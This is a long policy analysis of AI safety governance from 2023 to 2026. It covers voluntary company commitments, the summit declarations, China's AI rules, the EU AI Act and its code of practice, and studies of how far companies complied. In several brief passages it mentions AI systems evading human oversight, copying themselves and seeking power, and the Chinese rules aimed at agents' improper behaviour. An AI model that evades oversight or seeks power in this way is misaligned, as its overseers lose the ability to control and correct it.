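The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers call such testing red-teaming when testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The companies would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights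 from theft, and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. The other four promises were to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so a company could release a model as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-4 without testing it. Ee and O'Brien (2023) point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies also did not agree on when a developer should publish a model's weights, which lets others modify it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this omission "a gaping hole". Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that month, and a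 version without safeguards appeared online within a day.

Although only seven companies signed the pledges, they accounted for most frontier AI development. Scharre's colleague Tim Fist noted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that few others had the expertise and supercomputers to build such systems. Another colleague, Noah Greene, thought the United States was well placed to lead international work on AI because the leading laboratories were there.

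Rivalry with China directly influenced one of the eight promises. Ee and O'Brien connect the promise to protect model weights with warnings from US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, that adversaries such as China might steal leading models. Domestic concerns explain the other seven. The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) reports that the public worried about AI that could deceive people, and that the White House wanted commitments in place while it pressed Congress for laws. The White House consulted 20 other governments, including those of Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, but not China's.

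### Washington's moves before the summit

On 30 October 2023, the G7 published its code and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The United Kingdom opened its summit at Bletchley Park two days later.

Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, had begun work on the group's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code repeats most of the White House commitments and adds work on technical standards and protection for personal data and intellectual property. It also names a few more dangers, such as models that train other models. The code is voluntary, and the governments put off deciding how to monitor it. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to make those commitments apply beyond the United States. The G7 also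 asked developers not to build systems that undermine democratic values, a request Beijing would have found hard to endorse.

Biden's order was the only one of the five texts to impose legal duties on companies. The order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what they were training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights and what their red-teaming had found, but they did not need permission to release a model.

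The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than about 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a cluster of that size would need about 100,000 of them. At its theoretical peak, it would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 12 days. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. This was an early response to the renting of chips, which the department restricted three years later. Donald Trump rescinded the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

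On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would found its own AI safety institute to test advanced models. On its own, the timing is weak evidence that the US government did not want to leave AI safety to the British, because the White House had announced in July that an executive order was coming and the G7 had started its AI process in May.

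### How Britain came to convene

The United Kingdom could host a meeting on frontier AI that included both the United States and China. Until then, Western governments had discussed AI in the G7 and the OECD, and China belongs to neither. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records a discussion among experts before the summit. Several of them thought the summit might be a brief chance to include China, which they believed would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had begun drafting without it.

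Britain also had the support of the White House, which had praised its plans for a summit when announcing the company pledges in July. Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London. The British government wanted influence over a technology developed mostly in other countries, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) judged that the summit could help it gain some.

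Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's invitation to China divided his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", as quoted in The Independent. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He said that inviting China might not have been easy but was right, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

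Both men and women in this dispute were arguing about compliance with an agreement that contained almost nothing to comply with.

 The Bletchley Declaration set no test that a government or company could fail.

### China at Bletchley and Seoul

Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui represented China on the first day, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They say that developers of such models are particularly responsible for testing them, and they commit to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Each country would then make its own policies.

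On the second day, Britain held a session on testing models before and after release. The UK government's statement on the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU as participants, but not China. When a journalist asked why China had been left out, Sunak did not answer directly, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The next day, Wu's ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, The Japan Times (2023) reported. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that he was in closed-door meetings that day. China therefore took part in more of the summit than Britain acknowledged at the time.

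Six months later, the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul. The same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed the leaders' text, which is reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make chemical weapons or evading human oversight. China did not sign that statement either, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes. It is unclear from the lists of signatories whether China declined or was never asked.

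Rivalry is a likely reason the group on testing was smaller. Its members planned to share evaluation results, which can reveal what a model can do and how to misuse it, and spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests". But Beijing also had different aims. At Bletchley, Wu called for developers to release AI on open-source terms, according to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, and two weeks earlier China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Letting a few Western governments inspect closed American models offered China little of what it was asking for.

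### The Seoul commitments

The Chinese company Zhipu was one of 16 companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes its chief executive, Peng Zhang, on the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". Nine of the 16 were American. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies with the largest number of notable models in 2025, did not join.

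The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) goes further than the White House list by committing each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

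The signatories also affirmed most of the July 2023 promises, sometimes in the same words. In both texts, companies commit to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

The idea of a published framework came from the industry and the researchers around it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a company first tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers said they had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. Britain and South Korea then turned a practice of a few US companies into an international expectation, with the governments leading on the agenda, the companies leading on practice, and each side needing the other.

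### Whether the companies kept their promises

Nobody in government checked whether companies carried out the White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check using public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using evidence the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

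The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Companies that made no audio or images received full marks for watermarking them, which raised the average. Without the four watermarking indicators, it would be about 47%. But companies received no credit for promises they kept without publishing evidence, which lowered the average.

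That matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and no other company met all three indicators.) So the promise most closely connected with Chinese espionage had the least public evidence behind it. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators.

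The scores cannot show that the pledges changed how companies behaved. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell the models.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection, Mistral and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute as having published none, while IBM and Samsung had released related documents that did not cover severe risks across their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies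 that did not keep the promise.

Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries, including none of the three from China. Rivalry does not explain this pattern well, since France's Mistral had not published a framework either. US companies had invented the format, and several already had one in place when they signed.

The companies had also promised to do more than publish a framework. METR found that nine of the 12 published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment of a model and eight set conditions for halting its development. Eight of the 20 companies had therefore published conditions for carrying out the pledge that the British government had advertised most prominently, not to develop a model whose risks are too high.

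*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry would naturally do badly by the standards of much older ones. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

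Much of the weakness comes from the wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to show that they broke a promise. Several also judged a model's risk relative to what competitors had released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without violating their own frameworks.

### Access before release

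A framework describes a company's intentions, but finding out what a new model can do requires testing it, and before release the model runs only on computers the developer controls. Britain had no law requiring companies to hand over unreleased models, and Biden's order required reports on tests but did not give officials access to the models. Governments at Bletchley therefore needed the companies to take part. Nine of the ten that joined the second-day session on testing were American-owned.

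Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and asked it to be ready to evaluate the models due in 2024. The American institute opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wang and colleagues, these allow the institute to access the companies' models directly and assess the risks. Of the 16 companies in their study, only these two met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

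The British institute depended on voluntary cooperation from companies that answered to another government, and the agreements from both summits reinforced this. At Bletchley, governments accepted responsibility for ensuring that models developed in their own countries were tested, and planned to share the results with others where it was safe. In Seoul, the companies promised to share details they could not publish with trusted actors, including their "home governments", which for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft meant the US government.

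Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and focused on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had been founded to make models safer, but it now also had competitive tasks, including evaluating adversaries' AI systems and guarding US companies against foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

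Access remained voluntary in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's text (Federal Register, 2026) presents the policy as serving both national security and "global AI dominance".

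The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. However, Biden required developers to report their tests but did not ask for the models, while Trump asked for the models but ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a company that refuses, which leaves agencies free to devise incentives to take part.

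## China and the European Union write the first binding rules

While Britain and the United States relied mostly on company promises, China and the European Union wrote binding rules. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. China was first to regulate what AI services show and tell the public, while the EU was first to make developers assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models.

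### Registration, labels and content rules in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the algorithm rules with three other agencies. The rules cover systems that rank, recommend or generate content, and they place extra duties on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Toner, Creemers and Webster's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), such a service must register within ten working days of launch and submit its own assessment of the algorithm. If the paperwork is complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a registration number, which the provider must display. The provider must also carry out a security assessment.

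Other articles resemble consumer and labour law more closely. Users can switch recommendations off, and platforms that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay and rest. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the off switch a global precedent but predicts difficulties in implementing the rules.

Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They require labels on the content and checks on users' real identities, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Chinese regulators finalised more detailed labelling rules in March 2025.

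The rules that matter most for developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. Providers must also take steps against discrimination and use training data from lawful sources. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can make a provider explain where its training data came from and how people labelled it. Providers of services with influence over public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

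These measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model of any size and use it internally without these duties. That is a large gap for frontier risks, because a model can escape its developer's control or help an attacker before its public release.

A technical standard, TC260-003, turns the principles into tests. According to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), developers sample 4,000 items from a training data source and reject the source if more than 200 (5%) are "illegal and negative". Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden output. Wong and Fedasiuk add that a model must be in the public registry before launch, whereas the 2022 text allowed ten working days after launch. If they are right, registration works in practice much like a licence.

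### Political control and safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it both for rules against helping someone build a biological weapon, which are AI safety rules in the ordinary sense, and for rules that stop a chatbot from discussing the killings in Beijing on 4 June 1989, which protect the Communist Party. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. A model can therefore presumably score better on safety by repeating the official position on Taiwan.

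Most of the 2023 measures are about content. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang identify information content as a particular concern of the measures, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Rivalry with the United States explains little about how these rules began, because the algorithm rules predate both ChatGPT and the US chip controls, and the Party had controlled online information long before either.

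If Chinese officials asked about cyberattacks as well as politics, their existing registration forms and security assessments would give them a good deal of information about frontier risks. By comparison, the US government received reports on the largest models under Biden's executive order for little more than a year before Trump rescinded it.

China's main document on frontier risks is voluntary. Under the CAC's guidance, the standards committee TC260 has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, most recently on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version was not binding but might indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, would follow. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development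 may outpace human control. It also recognises that an advanced system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

According to a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the framework's third version counts supply disruptions from other countries' export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI. On this reading, the risks Beijing lists include American policy. The commentary also finds that the framework covers threats to national ideology.

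The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced a framework closer to the ones companies promised in Seoul. Developed with Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, it defines "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies these lines to seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The framework does not bind companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

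China may be moving towards binding rules on loss of control. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies told developers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that this would be the world's first such standard. Open-weight models make enforcement harder because people can download and modify them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may regulate them in tiers.

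China's newest binding rules cover human-like AI services, such as virtual companions. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Latham & Watkins explain that providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and app stores must check that they have done so.

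These rules repeat the usual political prohibitions, but they also address serious harm to users. They apply based on the type of service rather than the model's capability, so they cover a simple companion chatbot but not a far more powerful system for scientific research.

### Whether Chinese companies face comparable restrictions

Binding rules have required Chinese companies to register algorithms since 2022 and to control the output of generative models since 2023. In many respects these rules are stricter than anything US federal law requires of a chatbot. American opponents of AI regulation often claim that Chinese developers face no comparable restrictions, but this is false as a general statement.

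The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) under the algorithm rules and twice that for the worst violations of the rules on human-like services. The power to suspend a service matters much more to a large company. The CAC said in June 2025 that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. A year later, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the new rules approached. Wong and Fedasiuk note that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, so the content rules evidently affect what companies release.

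The claim is closer to the truth for frontier risks. China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and human-like services do not require developers to test whether a model can help make weapons or evade human control. China has revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no new legal requirements in the added clause. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that, after the generative AI rules, the CAC preferred to work through TC260's documents and was in no hurry to add binding law.

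Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments and renewed them in 2025, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Experts have drafted general AI laws, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026, but China has not adopted one.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. All developers that put such a model on the EU market must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

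The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

However, compute is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. One of the most capable Chinese models of its time would therefore have stayed in the lower tier unless the European Commission had used its power to move smaller models up.

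Developers of upper-tier models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Companies had already agreed to much of this voluntarily in the White House and Seoul commitments.

Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

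The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote. The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began, according to Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier. The safety and security chapter calls for developers to write a safety framework and report to the Commission's AI Office on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

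Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must prove it in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The code therefore gives companies a legal incentive to sign, which the Seoul commitments did not.

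### Testing the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe companies following EU rules worldwide. The effect requires a market too large for them to leave, a strict regulator, and a product that is expensive to make in several versions.

Frontier models partly fit this description. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Texas. Companies can more easily vary features by region. Wong and Fedasiuk mention that Apple delayed several AI features in the EU because of friction with its digital rules, and that Meta held back its Llama models there. Both companies responded to European rules by limiting what they offered in Europe, without changing their products elsewhere.

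Almost all the leading US developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from about 26 at the start (Kroet, 2025). xAI was the only partial signatory, signing just the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The first list included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and no major Chinese developer had joined since. The table compares the companies that signed with those that METR counted as having published their own policies on severe risks.

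| Company | EU code | Published frontier safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not signed | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (China) | Not signed | No |

The influence ran mainly from these policies to the code. A few US companies had developed a practice, and European experts wrote it into a legal tool. Signing the code does not explain which companies have a policy, because five of METR's 12 companies with one are not on the Commission's list of signatories: Meta, Nvidia, Magic, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The dates don't fit a Brussels effect either. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks by the end of 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical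 Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), more than a year and a half before the code appeared.

The code may still make it harder for companies to abandon that practice. Until August 2025, a US developer that weakened its framework faced only public criticism. Now it may have to explain the change to the AI Office, which can examine how the company manages risks from a model that it also sells elsewhere. But there is little public evidence that the code has already changed what companies do outside Europe, and the table shows no sign that it has affected Chinese developers.

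China may have provided a clearer example of rules that take effect abroad through a product. Wong and Fedasiuk, American think-tank fellows who want Washington to counter Chinese influence, report that DeepSeek's models reflect Chinese political restrictions even when researchers download them and remove the basic filters. They attribute this to the restrictions' effect on the training data. Another possible cause is that much of the Chinese-language internet is censored before any developer samples it. In either case, a user in Nairobi or Berlin can receive answers shaped by Chinese censorship even if the local government has not adopted any Chinese rule.

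### US pressure and the Digital Omnibus

Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (quoted in Kroet). xAI criticised the chapters it had not signed as "overreach". Bertuzzi reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that they had a choice. Later that August, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US technology companies. By then the legal obligations for general-purpose models had taken effect, and the Commission left them in place.

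The Commission gave way on another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. In November 2025, it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The package postpones these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now begin in August 2028, a year later than planned. The package also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose AI, which the Commission gained the power to enforce on 2 August 2026.

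US pressure does not fully explain the delays. If Washington had dictated them, the rules for general-purpose models would have been the obvious ones to postpone, because they fall mainly on American developers. The delayed high-risk duties affect banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe, though they also apply to US software companies, which welcomed more time.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Standards bodies had also fallen behind on the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and the Commission gave this as its main reason for changing the dates.

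US–China rivalry probably influenced the decision less directly, through Europe's fear of falling behind both countries. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that the EU was losing ground to both in advanced technology and that complex regulation was part of the problem. A year later he called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI systems.

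## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the US refusal of global rules

The companies that accepted the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Many met the deadline, but none presented its framework at the summit, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. They showed new products instead. The French government had shifted the summit's focus from safety to "action", by which it mostly meant investment and adoption. India moved further in the same direction at the New Delhi summit a year later. The Trump administration liked the new focus but would not sign the Paris statement, and in New Delhi its delegate rejected global governance of AI altogether.

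### The Paris summit

France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries. The larger size made agreement harder, but it suited President Emmanuel Macron, who wanted to attract money to French AI. He announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion and boasted that France's nuclear plants could supply the electricity. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented plans worth €200 billion, three-quarters of it from private companies.

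Macron still supported regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In his closing address he also favoured cutting red tape, DW reported.

The joint statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its signatories agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Safety was now a secondary theme. In the copy from the Canadian Prime Minister's office, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

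People who wanted to discuss frontier risks did so at side events. The first International AI Safety Report, coordinated by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out a week before the summit. China also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though CSIS notes that it works differently from the British and American institutes.

### Vance's argument

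In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, US vice president JD Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that the new industrial revolution would never happen if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He also argued that regulation would protect large companies from smaller ones. He said the people who demand it most aggressively very often "already have an incumbent advantage", so a government should ask who benefits when a dominant company requests safety rules.

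That suspicion is reasonable, but Vance's main example, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), does not fit frontier AI. The GDPR imposes compliance costs on small firms as well as large ones. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply only to the most capable models, and the Seoul commitments only to companies that accepted them, so neither covers the start-ups and graduate students he said he wanted to protect. His argument would be stronger against a rule that required every new challenger to get a licence before training a large model.

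Vance also drew on the rivalry with China, saying that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. He warned other countries against buying these regimes' cheap, subsidised technology, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". But his specific complaints about regulation concerned European laws, and he said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

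He did say that "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, but the US position hardened over the following year.

### Why the US and the UK did not sign

China, India and most European governments signed the Paris statement. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported 60 signatories "so far", and CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and wanted to help set global AI rules, according to Adamson and Madhani's (2025) *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

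Law Gazette notes that the US government gave no official reasons for declining to sign the Paris summit statement. According to CSIS, the government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Trump administration has raised these objections to many international texts, and none is specific to AI or China.

A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI companies welcomed the government's refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with US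 partners.

Britain's later conduct gives more reason to doubt its official explanation for rejecting the Paris text. In 2026 Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less on governance and nothing on the threat AI poses to national security. Britain's stated objection to the Paris text applied at least as well to this one. Britain sided with Washington both times, though this doesn't prove that it was following the United States.

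### What the New Delhi Declaration commits anyone to

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 ended with a declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. Published counts differ because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. As of 31 May, the official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

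Governments this hostile to one another could agree because the text commits them to almost nothing. The endorsers "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. They "recognize" a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trusted AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The firmest promises are to work towards a shared understanding and to remain committed to "shared aspirations". The text sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty, and includes no test of whether a country has done anything.

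The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, had warned of catastrophic harm.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The declaration creates neither, and its preamble promises respect for national sovereignty, so the United States could endorse it without contradicting these statements. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with his advice, in the same speech, that countries not join international efforts that are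 "purely symbolic".

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, partly because Kratsios called regulatory frameworks necessary. In the speech, however, that passage is about earning the American public's trust through US policy. The change in the US position since Paris probably had more to do with the wording. The New Delhi text covers energy as a matter of efficiency and resilience and omits most of the language on sustainability and inclusion that Washington had reportedly objected to.

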